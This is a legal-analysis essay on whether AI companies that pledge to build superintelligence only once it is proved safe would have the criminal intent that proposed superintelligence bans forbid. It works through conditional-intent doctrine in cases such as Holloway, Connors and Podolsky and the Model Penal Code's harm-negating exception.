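# Conditional intent and developers who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe

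## What a ban on intending to build superintelligence would have to prove

Superintelligence commonly means an AI system that exceeds human ability across most domains. By most accounts, nobody has built one yet. Definitions differ on how capable such a system must be. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a programme from the campaign group ControlAI, describes systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), from Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would count any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". President Trump used the word more loosely in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence as a whole would be renamed "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie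 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts believe building superintelligence too early risks human extinction, geopolitical instability and catastrophic misuse. Legislators in Washington and London have responded with bills that would make developing it a crime. Several developers say they will go ahead only if they can do so safely. Whether a developer who says this has the state of mind that a ban would forbid is a question about conditional intent, which in criminal law means an intention to do something if, or only if, some condition holds.

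### Why a ban might turn on purpose

A law against machine guns can attach to the gun. A law against superintelligence has no object to attach to, and if it waited for one it might come too late. A lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong in 2025, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, makes this point about proposals to ban whatever AI could cause human extinction: a rule that depends on the final outcome cannot operate until the damage has happened. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across the board.)

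So a legislature has to intervene at an earlier stage, when the work looks like ordinary business. The chips, data and training methods that might produce superintelligence also produce translation tools and coding assistants. The goal of the people running a project may be what sets it apart.

Arms control has dealt with a similar overlap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, says the definition rests on the maker's intent. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, lists industry, agriculture, medicine and protection against chemical attack among the permitted purposes. The Convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the purpose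 its owner claims, which gives inspectors something to measure. There is no equally settled measure of how much computing is consistent with an innocent purpose in AI.

Some proposals already refer to developers' aims. ControlAI's plan calls for a ban on the "deliberate development" of superintelligence, and a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would bar states from developing it or seeking to develop it. The treaty would also bar work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would similarly restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. The LessWrong lawyer wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, at precise thresholds like the limits in nuclear rules, which are set in kilograms of plutonium.

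In the LessWrong discussion *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, one reply distinguishes a policy that makes it illegal to do research "with the explicit intent of creating AGI" from one that results in nobody anywhere doing research that could lead to AGI. As a comparison, the writer cites US export rules on strong encryption, which for a time made intentional export illegal but didn't prevent it. A ban based on intent is narrower. It leaves ordinary AI work alone, but prosecutors have to prove what someone intended. A developer's promise about safety matters most under this kind of ban, because under a strict limit on computing, a company that exceeded the limit would be guilty whatever it had promised.

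### Act and mental element

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove both an act and the state of mind that accompanied it, called the mental element or *mens rea*. Daydreaming about burglary is therefore not a crime, and neither is taking someone else's umbrella by mistake.

The Model Penal Code has the most orderly vocabulary for the mental element of a crime. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted it in 1962 as a template for legislatures. It binds courts only where a legislature has enacted it, though many American states have borrowed from it. The text, reprinted by Open Casebook, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and it defines "with intent" as "purposely".

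A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a sentencing case available on FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. To act knowingly, a person must be aware that the result is practically certain, "whatever his affirmative desire", according to the opinion as quoted in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. He would prefer an empty road, but he knows that the car will run the person over.

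For recklessness, Justice Kavanaugh (2021), in *Borden v. United States*, dissenting, described someone who drives at 80 miles an hour through a neighbourhood and hits a child. The driver neither wanted the injury nor thought it practically certain. He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. (A negligent driver is one who should have been aware of such a risk and was not.)

A motive is the reason behind a purpose. A woman who steals a bicycle to give it to a poor student has a generous motive, but she still has the purpose of depriving the owner of it. Courts may consider motive at sentencing, but a good motive does not ordinarily negate intent.

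Hope is weaker than purpose. A commuter who hopes his rival's train will be late is not acting to make it late. Under the Code, however, hope can satisfy the purpose requirement when an offence depends on a surrounding fact rather than a result. A smuggler who hopes his sealed crate contains cigarettes acts purposely with respect to the cigarettes, even if he has never looked inside.

An AI team whose stated research goal is superintelligence has the purpose of creating it. A team that wants only a better programming assistant, but is practically certain that its next training run will produce a superintelligence, has knowledge. If that team instead sees only a substantial risk of that outcome and proceeds without justification, it is reckless. The wish to cure cancer with the finished system is a motive. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament,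 would expressly deny a defence to developers whose work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". A scientist at a weather-forecasting firm who would be glad to see superintelligence in her lifetime only hopes for it.

Under the Code, proof of purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge or recklessness, but proof of recklessness does not satisfy a requirement of purpose. If a statute prescribes no mental element, recklessness is enough by default. A bare prohibition on "developing superintelligence" could therefore cover a team that built it recklessly as well as one that set out to build it, while a ban that requires purpose would cover only the second.

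### The model offence and the conditional developer

The model offence is a simplified crime that isolates the difficulty. A person commits it by carrying out AI development with the purpose of creating superintelligence. No legislature has enacted it in those words, and real drafts are longer.

The act is easy to prove because every AI company carries out AI development, so the case would depend almost entirely on the mental element. The prosecution must show that creating superintelligence was the company's conscious object when it did the work. "Person" in the Code includes a corporation where relevant, and in practice the evidence would be what the company's leaders decided, wrote and paid for. An aim to build something merely very capable would not be enough, even if the result met the definition of superintelligence.

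A developer could commit the model offence without succeeding in building superintelligence, much as someone who enters a building to steal commits burglary even if he leaves with nothing. The offence therefore resembles inchoate offences such as attempt and conspiracy, which are complete before the intended harm occurs. Its wording also doesn't include the word "safe", so on a literal reading a company that set out to build a harmless superintelligence would be guilty.

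The defendant is an imagined company, the conditional developer, which announces, "We will build superintelligence only once it is proved safe." The requirement of proof is the safety condition. Suppose for now that the company means what it says. Meanwhile, it hires researchers, buys chips and trains increasingly capable models, none of which it regards as superintelligent.

The company's statement that it would build superintelligence "only once" it is proved safe is ambiguous. Taken strictly, it makes proof of safety necessary for building but not sufficient. The company rules out building without proof and leaves open whether it would build with it. Most listeners, however, will hear a plan to build, subject to a condition. A prosecutor would stress the plan, while defence counsel would stress the condition.

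### What "only if safe" can mean

Safety conditions also vary in substance, along three lines that matter to the mental element.

"Building" covers research into methods, the training run that produces the system, and its release to users, and a developer's safety condition could apply to any of these. A company that applies it only to release will train the superintelligence, test it, and keep it off the market if the tests go badly. That company unconditionally intends to create superintelligence, and it will have completed the model offence before its condition applies. If the condition applies to training, the company intends to create the system only if it is first proved safe, which presupposes that somebody can prove a system safe before it exists. A condition on research is the most demanding, and perhaps unworkable, because the proof may itself take research. Existing promises also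 differ in which act they cover. A September 2026 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta and OpenAI on halting "development" and Anthropic on pausing "scaling" or delaying "deployment".

If the company judges whether the condition is met, the condition is only as firm as the company's own opinion, and the company has money at stake. An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, can refuse when the company wants approval. A broader test is scientific consensus together with public support. The You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the October 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a prohibition to last until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public buy-in. More than 800 prominent figures signed, according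 to a signatory's commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Consensus is harder to buy than an auditor's approval, but nobody officially certifies it, so a company could wait indefinitely or declare it reached too soon.

A developer may also leave the judgment to the law. A company that will build superintelligence only when a statute permits it does not intend a criminal act, since building it would be lawful by then. This differs from promising to build it only once it is safe, because a safe system could still be illegal under a permanent ban such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues describe, the prohibition lasts only until AI development can proceed without the catastrophic risks. That ban and the promise to build only once it is safe would have much the same condition, and the dispute would be over who decides whether it has been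 met.

Suppose a company promises to build superintelligence only if it is proved safe, but adds, in public or in private, that it will build anyway if a less careful rival is about to get there first. It then intends, in that case, to build a superintelligence that nobody has proved safe, which the promise seemed to exclude. A government order or the prospect of insolvency could work in the same way. The exception need not be in writing. Purpose is a state of mind, so it depends on what the people in charge are actually resolved to do, and a published policy is only evidence of that.

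Two companies could both say publicly that they would build superintelligence only if it proved safe, and mean very different things. One might refuse to begin training until an independent regulator is satisfied, with no exceptions. The other might train as soon as it can, judge safety for itself before release, and drop the condition if a competitor pulls ahead.

### Three possible answers

No published work appears to apply the law of conditional intent to a ban on superintelligence. The LessWrong lawyer's post comes closest, but it proposes dropping the intent requirement, so it does not discuss conditional promises. Applying the doctrine to AI developers is therefore new reasoning from statutes and cases about other crimes, and no court has tested it.

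There are three ways to read the intent of a company that would build superintelligence only if it proved safe. The condition may change nothing, because a person who intends to act only in certain circumstances still intends to act. The US Supreme Court held this in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) of a carjacker who was ready to use violence if his victims resisted. Or the condition may remove the forbidden purpose, because a superintelligence proved safe lacks the danger that the ban exists to prevent, and the Model Penal Code makes an exception for conditions that negate the harm an offence is meant to prevent. Or the company may not yet intend to build, because it has settled only what it would need to know before deciding.

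## The case that a condition leaves the intent intact

People attach conditions, spoken or not, to nearly everything they intend to do. A man who plans to fly to Lisbon on Friday will stay home if the airline cancels the flight, but on Thursday he still intends to go. On this view, a developer that says it will build superintelligence only if it proves safe also intends to build it, and a law against developing AI for that purpose applies to the developer from the day the work begins.

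The main American authority for this view is a case about stolen cars, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999).

### Three carjackings in New York

In September 1994 Teddy Arnold recruited his son, Vernon Lennon, to steal cars for a "chop shop" in Queens, where stolen vehicles were taken apart. Lennon brought in François Holloway and a third man. They agreed to use a gun, and Lennon showed the others a .32 calibre revolver. The Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Holloway v. U.S.* (1998), describes three carjackings. On 14 October Lennon and Holloway followed a 69-year-old man home in his Nissan. Lennon pointed the revolver at him and demanded his keys. The man handed over his house keys, and gave up the car only after Lennon threatened again to shoot. The next day they took a Toyota from a woman. Then they took a Mercedes from a man, and Holloway punched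 him in the face when he hesitated, but nobody fired a shot in any of the three carjackings.

Lennon pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. He said the plan was to steal the cars without harming the drivers, but that he would have used the gun if any of them had given him a "hard time".

Prosecutors had charged Holloway under 18 U.S.C. § 2119, which punishes anyone who takes a motor vehicle from another person by violence or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The original 1992 statute applied to carjackers "possessing a firearm", but in 1994 Congress replaced the firearm requirement with the intent requirement. The maximum sentence is 15 years if nobody is seriously injured, 25 years if somebody is, and life imprisonment or death if somebody dies.

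Holloway argued that he had no such intent because the plan was to hurt nobody. The trial judge told the jurors that using a gun merely to frighten a driver would not prove the intent. Over the defence's objection, he added that intent is sometimes conditional, and that the prosecution had proved this intent if they were sure beyond reasonable doubt that Holloway intended to cause death or serious harm to drivers who refused to give up their cars. Holloway had carried no gun, so the jury also had to infer that he shared Lennon's intention, and the punch was some evidence that he did. The jury convicted him of all three carjackings. He received 151 months for those and another 45 years on the firearms charges.

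Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the instruction was right. The Ninth Circuit had said in another case that a conditional intent to harm was not enough. On 2 March 1999, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Holloway's convictions by seven votes to two.

### How Justice Stevens read the statute

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, imagined a carjacker who is pointing a gun at a driver and has already decided to shoot unless he gets the keys. Stevens thought the carjacker plainly intends, at that moment, to do the driver serious harm.

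Holloway argued that the statute's plain words covered only an unconditional intent, and that Congress would have added "if necessary" had it wanted to cover more. Stevens replied that a statute with that phrase would not cover a carjacker who means to shoot the driver whatever happens, unless Congress added still more words. The actual statute neither mentions nor excludes either kind of intent, and Stevens concluded that the most natural reading covers both.

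Stevens then reasoned that the phrase about intent describes the taking of the car, so the jury must consider the defendant's state of mind at the moment he demands the car or takes control of it. The driver's response comes too late to change that state of mind. Holloway's reading would in effect turn a requirement about state of mind into a requirement of a further act, because prosecutors would have to show that he had tried to hurt someone.

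The Department of Justice had made a related point. For some crimes, the prosecution must prove that the intended result occurred. Murder requires a death, and once someone has deliberately killed, it hardly matters whether his plan was conditional the week before. Other crimes, such as carjacking under section 2119, require an intention but do not require that anyone fulfil it. Yaffe (2004), in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, gives the example of possessing an illegal drug with intent to distribute it, a much more serious crime than possession alone. In such cases the condition may not have come true by the time of the trial, and the jury has to decide how to treat a plan that nobody carried out. The model offence has the same structure, because a developer can commit it before any superintelligence exists.

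Stevens's third consideration was Congress's aim. Most carjackers would rather take the car without shooting anyone, so a statute confined to those determined to hurt the driver even if the driver complied would miss most of the conduct that Congress wanted to deter. Stevens had little direct evidence of that aim. He cited general remarks by two members of Congress about toughening the law, and conceded that the record was sparse. The government had a better argument from the statute itself, which covers cars taken by mere "intimidation" and sets a basic penalty for cases where nobody suffers serious injury. Few real cases would fit either provision if the statute required an unconditional intent to maim or kill.

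Finally, Stevens presumed that Congress knew the cases and treatises that accepted conditional intent, though he acknowledged that courts in North Carolina and Ohio had rejected it. He also cited the Model Penal Code, which makes an exception for conditions that negate the harm a law is meant to prevent. That exception could not help Holloway, because the driver's surrender of the car was the harm Congress wanted to stop.

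Under the holding, the government must prove that the defendant would at least have tried to harm the driver seriously if he had needed to. A carjacker who is bluffing lacks that intent, even though he takes the car by intimidation. Conditional intent also requires more than foreseeing that something bad might happen. The appeals court that heard Holloway's case before the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who decides to shoot a driver if the driver resists has planned for the death as well as foreseen it. Stevens declined to apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a doubtful criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because he did not think enough doubt remained. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented, mainly over the ordinary meaning of "intent".

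### Conditions a defendant has no right to impose

The U.S. Supreme Court treated *People v. Connors*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1912, as the leading authority. In April 1911, armed men from one steamfitters' union walked into an unfinished ice plant in Chicago where members of a rival union were installing pipes. They pointed revolvers at a worker named Morgan Bell and told him to take off his overalls and leave, or they would fill him full of holes. He began to undress. The police arrived before anybody fired, and a jury convicted four of the men of assault with intent to murder. On appeal, the men argued that they had intended to kill Bell only if he refused, and that the crime required a definite intention to kill him.

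The Illinois judges upheld the convictions, but for a different reason than the one Stevens later gave in Holloway. They reasoned that nobody has a right to expect other people to submit to an illegal demand, so a court should judge the gunmen as though they had made no demand. Without the demand, the gunmen were pointing loaded revolvers and intending to fire them. The judges would have treated an impossible demand the same way, finding that a man who says he will shoot unless his victim jumps over the building intends to shoot.

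The Illinois judges had to distinguish a contrary Mississippi case from 1877, *Hairston v. State*. Hairston was helping a labourer move his furniture off a plantation when the labourer's employer, who was owed money, took hold of the mules. Hairston drew a pistol and threatened to shoot anyone who stopped them. The Mississippi court reversed his conviction for assault with intent to murder but let a conviction for simple assault stand. The Illinois judges reasoned that Hairston had a right to insist that the employer let go of the mules, while the steamfitters had no right to make Bell undress.

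The idea is older than *Connors*. In 1837 a man raised a club over a woman's head and told her he would strike if she said a word. A federal court in Washington found that he intended to strike if she broke "a condition which he had no right to impose", and the Department of Justice quoted those words to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1998. The Supreme Court of California used nearly the same wording in 1857. Stevens drew on this line of cases when he wrote that a defendant cannot cancel a forbidden intent by making the victim meet a condition the defendant has no right to impose.

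All these defendants made demands of someone. The rule explains why a victim's obedience does not excuse the person holding the weapon. It offers little guidance on conditions about the state of the world, such as whether a house is empty or a guard is asleep, and a developer's safety condition is of this kind.

### Robbers, drug buyers and a careful arsonist

English courts have dealt with conditions about the world mainly in conspiracy cases. The Criminal Law Act 1977 makes it a crime to agree on a course of conduct that will "necessarily amount to or involve the commission of any offence". Under *R v Reed* (1982) and *R v Saik* (2006), this covers two robbers who will go ahead only if no police are around, even though their plan might not end in a robbery. They have agreed to rob and intend to rob, because they will carry out the robbery if events allow it.

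Saik himself won his appeal on a different point. He had agreed to convert money that turned out to be suspect. According to *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006), a summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, he was not guilty of conspiracy to launder it because he did not know, and so did not intend, that the money would be the proceeds of crime. Reasonable grounds for suspicion could support a conviction for laundering but not for conspiring to launder. Engineers who merely suspect that their next model may turn out to be superintelligent have not, on this reasoning, agreed to create a superintelligence, but those who have agreed to create one if the safety tests go well are in the same position as the robbers.

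Child (2017), in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, goes further and says that an intention about future conduct is always conditional. A woman may intend to rob a shop only if she cannot pay her rent, which is an explicit condition. She also would not rob the shop if she found it surrounded by police, and that condition is implicit because she may never have thought about it. If Child is right, there is no separate class of conditional intentions for the law to treat with suspicion. Even a company that had resolved to build superintelligence at any cost would presumably stop if it went bankrupt or if its own engineers convinced it that the system would kill them. If having any stopping point meant that a developer lacked the purpose of building superintelligence, no developer could have that purpose.

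Alexander and Kessler (1997), in *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, find support for part of this in the rules on renunciation. In most American states, a person who has started on an inchoate crime can escape liability by abandoning it. That rule makes sense only if someone who would stop in certain circumstances can still have the required purpose. Their point is about circumstances that the person has not built into the plan, like the unnoticed police cordon, so it offers less support when a company has written the condition into its policy and announced it to the press.

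American courts have also considered explicit conditions, including ones that the defendants hoped would be met. The drug dealers in *United States v. Anello* (1985) and *United States v. Dworken* (1988) would complete a deal only if the quality or the terms satisfied them, and a federal appeals court held that this was no defense. An English textbook quoted by the Department of Justice gives a simpler example, in which a burglar who breaks in to steal one particular object, if it is there, intends to steal. The burglar threatens nobody and hopes to find the object.

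The case closest to a safety condition is *United States v. Podolsky* (1986), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Donald Podolsky, a fireman, agreed to burn down a vacant building at 2436 West Division Street for $5,000. The government informant who had made the offer then asked him to burn number 2438, which had people in it. Podolsky had made clear that he would not knowingly set fire to an occupied building, because he did not want to kill anybody. He demanded assurances that everyone would be out, and the informant gave them. One night Podolsky and an accomplice arrived at number 2438 with flammable materials, saw a light in a window, and called it off. They went to burn number 2436 instead, where federal agents were waiting.

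The trial judge convicted Podolsky of conspiring to burn number 2438. Podolsky argued on appeal that there was no such conspiracy, because his agreement depended on the building being empty and apparently it never was. Judge Richard Posner rejected this argument, writing that every conspiracy is conditional to some extent because nobody agrees to go through with a plan no matter what. The lighted window was bad luck that made the plan fail, but the agreement was still a criminal conspiracy.

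Posner distinguished an agreement to commit arson from an agreement to negotiate about it. If Podolsky had only offered to discuss number 2438 once everyone was out, he would have agreed only to negotiate. The recorded conversation showed that he had agreed to the arson itself. After a good deal of back and forth about the occupants, the informant asked him whether he was going to do it or not, and Podolsky said "Sure." For the conditional developer, the equivalent evidence would be a board resolution on what to do once the proof of safety arrived. The argument in this section applies to a company whose board has committed to building at that point, rather than to discussing whether to build.

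### Katyal's objection

The law professor Neal Katyal argues in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose* (1996) that the Model Penal Code is wrong to treat a conditional purpose like any other without considering how likely the condition is to come true. He says the Code therefore treats all threats as equal, blurs the four states of mind it carefully separated, and comes close to punishing thoughts. This matters because the Code generally grades attempt, conspiracy and solicitation as seriously as the intended offence. Katyal would amend it to take probability into account.

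His objection is strong when applied to superintelligence. Suppose two companies both promise to build it only once it is proved safe. One expects a proof within three years and has reserved the data centre. The other puts the chance of anyone finding a proof this century at perhaps 1%, and keeps a small team on the problem just in case. It seems odd to say that they have the same criminal purpose, and odder to expose them to the same sentence.

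Some judges have shared the worry. In *Anello*, the court suggested that liability for a conditional conspiracy should depend on how likely the condition was to come true. Posner's answer in *Podolsky*, ten years before Katyal wrote, is still the best. He reasoned that all agreements have conditions, so a test of likelihood could turn every conspiracy trial into an argument about odds. The federal conspiracy statute already requires that somebody take a step towards carrying out the plan, which rules out most idle boasts. His example of a boast was an agreement to horsewhip the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin if he ever showed his face on Rush Street in Chicago. Posner thought probability still mattered as evidence, because the more fantastic the condition, the less likely it is that the person really agreed to commit a crime. If everyone knew from the start that the condition could never be met,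 the agreement was only a figure of speech. He left open how to treat a condition that was possible but very unlikely.

The definition of purpose also helps to answer Katyal. Probability helps to define knowledge and recklessness under the Code, but purpose depends on what the person is trying to bring about. A poisoner who gives himself one chance in twenty of success still has the purpose of killing, and it is hard to see why the odds of a condition being met should matter more than the odds of the poison working. Child similarly observes that if someone plotted to kill after winning the lottery twice, and then did win twice and kill, nobody would treat the long odds as mitigation.

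Posner's approach distinguishes the two companies without a new rule. A company that reserves a data centre is behaving as if it expects to use it, and a jury could infer a settled plan to build. The small team is weaker evidence of such a plan. If its leaders believe that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, their promise to build one after such a proof amounts to a refusal. Katyal's remaining complaint is about punishment. A sincere plan with a remote condition seems less dangerous than one that is about to go ahead, and under this approach prosecutors would have to account for that difference when deciding whether to charge, or courts when sentencing.

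### Putting the developer in the carjacker's place

Suppose the conditional developer is on trial for the model offence. Its board has resolved to build superintelligence once outside auditors certify that the system is safe. No auditor has done so yet, but the company has spent two years training larger and larger models. The prosecution relies on *Holloway*.

The text favours the prosecution because the model offence mentions no conditions. If the carjacking statute, which is also silent on conditions, covers both conditional and unconditional intent, the model offence should too. Adding "if safe" to cover conditional intent explicitly would create the problem Stevens pointed out, because the offence would then seem to exclude a company that intends to build regardless.

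The argument about timing applies here too, though less neatly. The jury would examine the company's state of mind during the work, whether or not the auditors were ever satisfied. In *Holloway*, however, the period at issue lasted a few seconds, the gun was already out, and the shot depended only on the driver's answer. A developer may work for ten years before anyone can say whether the condition holds. In that time directors leave, evidence accumulates, and the company may change its mind. The company can still have the purpose today, since people do form firm plans a decade ahead, but a jury would have more reason to ask how firm this one was.

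The argument from the legislature's aim is stronger for superintelligence than it was for cars. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to stop or wait in some circumstances. If such a promise meant that a company lacked the forbidden purpose, a ban would apply only to companies willing to say they would build an unsafe superintelligence. Any company could avoid the ban by having a lawyer draft a one-sentence promise. A legislature that banned the pursuit of superintelligence is unlikely to have wanted that result, unless it objected only to recklessness about safety.

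The comparison has so far favoured the prosecution, but the table shows that the developer's condition works quite differently from the carjacker's, and that Podolsky's condition falls between the two.

| | Carjacker in *Holloway* | Arsonist in *Podolsky* | Conditional developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will act if | the driver resists | the building is empty | the system is proved safe |
| Act in question | shooting the driver | burning the building | creating superintelligence |
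| Hopes the condition comes true | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for the condition | to get the car without a shooting | to avoid killing anyone | to avoid a catastrophe |
| Demands something of a victim | Yes | No | No |

The developer hopes its condition will be met, and in this respect its intent is easier to establish than the conditional intent that was enough to convict Holloway. Lennon did not want to shoot anybody, so it takes some argument to call a shooting his conscious object. The developer, however, wants to build superintelligence and is spending heavily to find out whether it may. Even Justice Scalia, who dissented because the carjacker hoped his condition would not be met, allowed that a person can be said to "intend" a trip that depends on a bonus he hopes for and expects.

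The absence of a victim helps the defence, but only against the *Connors* line of cases. The Illinois judges ignored the gunmen's condition because it was an illegal demand. Waiting for proof of safety is legal, and most people would want a developer to do so. A court that ignored the safety condition would treat a cautious company like one that had announced it would build whatever the danger. The prosecution therefore has to accept the condition and argue that a plan to build only after proof of safety is still a plan to build. *Holloway*'s reasoning about text and timing supports that argument, as do *Reed*, *Saik* and *Podolsky*, but the rule about conditions a defendant has no right to impose does not.

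*Hairston* helps the developer somewhat, since it suggests that a proper condition can count in a defendant's favour. But the comparison is limited, because Hairston was protecting his mules from a man who was interfering with them, and he threatened to act only if the man persisted. The developer will build if its own research succeeds, whether or not anyone else does anything wrong.

The most important difference is that the safety condition exists to prevent harm. Holloway's drivers would lose their cars or possibly their lives. The conditional developer won't build the system if the proof fails, and if the proof succeeds and is sound, the system is safe. Stevens could therefore describe the carjacker's condition as itself the evil Congress had in mind, a description that doesn't fit a safety test.

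The Department of Justice argued that the rule of lenity mainly protects people whose conduct might otherwise appear innocent, and that Holloway, who had robbed three people at gunpoint, was clearly not one of them. Training an AI model is lawful when the company has no forbidden purpose, so the developer's liability would depend entirely on how a court read a phrase about its state of mind. A judge who found the phrase ambiguous would have a better reason than Stevens had to read it narrowly.

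*Podolsky* is most useful on whether a protective condition also affects the intent. Podolsky sincerely wanted the building to be empty. He insisted on this when he took the job and acted on it when he saw the light, but he was still guilty because the statute forbade burning the building whether or not anyone was inside. The model offence, as written, similarly forbids pursuing superintelligence and does not mention danger. On that reading, the developer's caution is to its credit but does not change its purpose. The comparison would fail if the ban were really aimed at unsafe superintelligence. The nearest equivalent would then be a law against burning occupied buildings, and a man who will burn only empty ones does not intend to break that law.

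## The case that a safety condition removes what the law forbids

Section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code* turns the point about the arsonist and the empty building into a general rule. Where an offence requires a particular purpose, a conditional purpose is enough, unless the condition negates the "harm or evil" that the law is meant to prevent. The Supreme Court applied the principle in the first half of this rule to Holloway. The exception, for what may be called harm-negating conditions, is the best defence for a developer who will build superintelligence only with proof that it is safe, since danger is the usual reason for wanting to ban it.

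### Why consent and ownership defeat an intent

The Code's drafters illustrated the exception with an example that appears in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* in *Holloway*. A man who commits an assault does not commit it with intent to rape if he means to have sex only if the "mature victim" consents. The law of rape exists to prevent sex without consent, and his plan does not include that harm because he will stop if she refuses.

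The word "mature" matters because a child's agreement has no legal effect. A man who would have sex with a child only if the child agreed has set a condition that does not remove the harm.

In a leading treatise, Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott give an example about larceny, the crime of taking someone's property to deprive them of it permanently. A man picks up an umbrella, intending to keep it if it is his and to return it if it is his neighbour's. Larceny law protects owners from losing their property, and here the owner ends up with the umbrella either way. The same reasoning would protect someone who enters a warehouse intending to take a crate only if it belongs to him.

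In the second example, the man knows that the umbrella is his neighbour's and plans to return it only if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune. If she leaves him nothing, he will keep the umbrella, and his neighbour will suffer the loss that larceny law exists to prevent. LaFave and Scott concluded that this condition does not help him. Both men would return the umbrella in some circumstances, but only the first would return it whenever keeping it would deprive somebody else. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a similar case in *State v. Simonson* (1974). If someone conceals stolen goods and will return them only for a reward, an owner who won't pay loses the goods, and the court held that a person who does this has the wrongful intent.

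### State versions and a shortage of cases

Some states have enacted the rule almost word for word. Under the Hawaii Legislature's *Conditional intent* (1972), it is "immaterial" that an intent was conditional unless the condition negates the harm or evil that the law seeks to prevent. The official commentators called this a common-sense result and expected that such exceptions "will not be many", but thought the distinction worth stating.

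They repeated the drafters' example about consent and compared it with a burglar who will steal only if nobody else is in the building. His condition makes the burglary less dangerous, but he still plans to steal, so the law does not excuse him. They also noted that the man in the consent example would most likely be guilty of assault. The exception removes only one intent, and other laws still apply to the rest of the conduct. A developer who escaped a ban through this exception could still be breaking a licensing rule or a limit on computing.

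Delaware's version (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 254. Conditional intention*) is nearly identical. If either state passed the model offence and said nothing more about conditions, a court trying a developer there would have to decide which harm the legislature meant to prevent.

It would find little case law to help. The Department of Justice cited about two dozen decisions on conditional intent in crimes other than carjacking, the oldest from 1806, but illustrated the exception only with hypothetical examples. A few of those decisions favoured defendants on other grounds. In *McKinnon v. United States* (1994), for instance, the District of Columbia's highest court indicated that a plan to use a weapon only if someone interrupts a burglary would not support a burglary conviction. The exception cannot explain that view, because a burglar who carried out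 the plan would harm someone.

Government lawyers defending a conviction had no reason to look for acquittals, so their list may have missed some. Prosecutors also have little reason to charge a man who was only checking whose umbrella he had picked up. So the shortage of cases does not show that judges dislike the exception, but a developer relying on it would have few precedents to cite.

### What the exception is worth in federal court

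Congress has not enacted the Code. Justice Thomas pointed out in his *Holloway* dissent that Title 18, the main collection of federal criminal statutes, has no general section on conditional intent, whereas Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania each have one. A federal judge may therefore find section 2.02(6) persuasive but does not have to follow it. The U.S. Supreme Court cited it in *Holloway* only as support. The exception could not help a carjacker, so the majority did not have to decide whether a condition that did negate the harm would defeat intent under federal law.

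A developer would still have some support for relying on the exception. The Department of Justice told the Court that a condition may rule out liability in "limited circumstances", so federal prosecutors would find it awkward to deny that the exception exists. Stevens also presumed that Congress knows the law of conditional intent when it legislates. If so, a Congress that banned superintelligence now would know the exception as well as the rule, since the Code states both in one sentence. Congress could prevent the argument by writing into the ban that a safety condition is no defence.

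Justice Scalia objected to the kind of inquiry that the exception requires. If "intent" covers conditional intent in some statutes but not others, he argued, judges will have to decide statute by statute, relying on "ephemeral" indications of what Congress wanted. He also gave two examples of people who would become serious criminals under a general rule that intent includes conditional intent. One is a man who buys cocaine for his own use and tells his wife that he could always resell it in an emergency. The other is a Canadian who enlists in his country's army while in the United States, ready to fight in all of Canada's wars, including a war against the United States that he neither expects nor wants.

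The exception would not protect either man, because the first would sell drugs if the emergency came and the second would fight the United States if the war came. A remote condition or a sympathetic defendant is not enough, since the exception depends on whether the harm would still occur once the condition was met.

### Running the developer through the test

Applying the exception takes three steps:

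1. Name the harm that the law exists to prevent.
2. Suppose that the condition comes true and the defendant goes ahead.
3. Ask whether the harm can still occur.

If the harm cannot occur, the condition defeats the intent, provided that the defendant really would hold back if the condition failed.

Suppose first that the legislature banned superintelligence to prevent a loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct the system or shut it down. The conditional developer will build only if it obtains proof of safety, and if that proof is sound, people remain in control and the harm does not occur. On this view, the company lacks the forbidden purpose, just as a man who will keep an umbrella only if it is his does not intend to steal.

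Now suppose the legislature objected to the existence of any superintelligence, perhaps because its members thought nobody should own one. The company again obtains its proof and builds. The condition has affected only the timing of the harm the legislature wanted to prevent, which is that a superintelligence exists. The company resembles Hawaii's burglar, who waits until the building is empty and then steals.

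The company has the same plan and is equally sincere in both versions. Whether it has committed a crime depends on what the legislature was trying to prevent.

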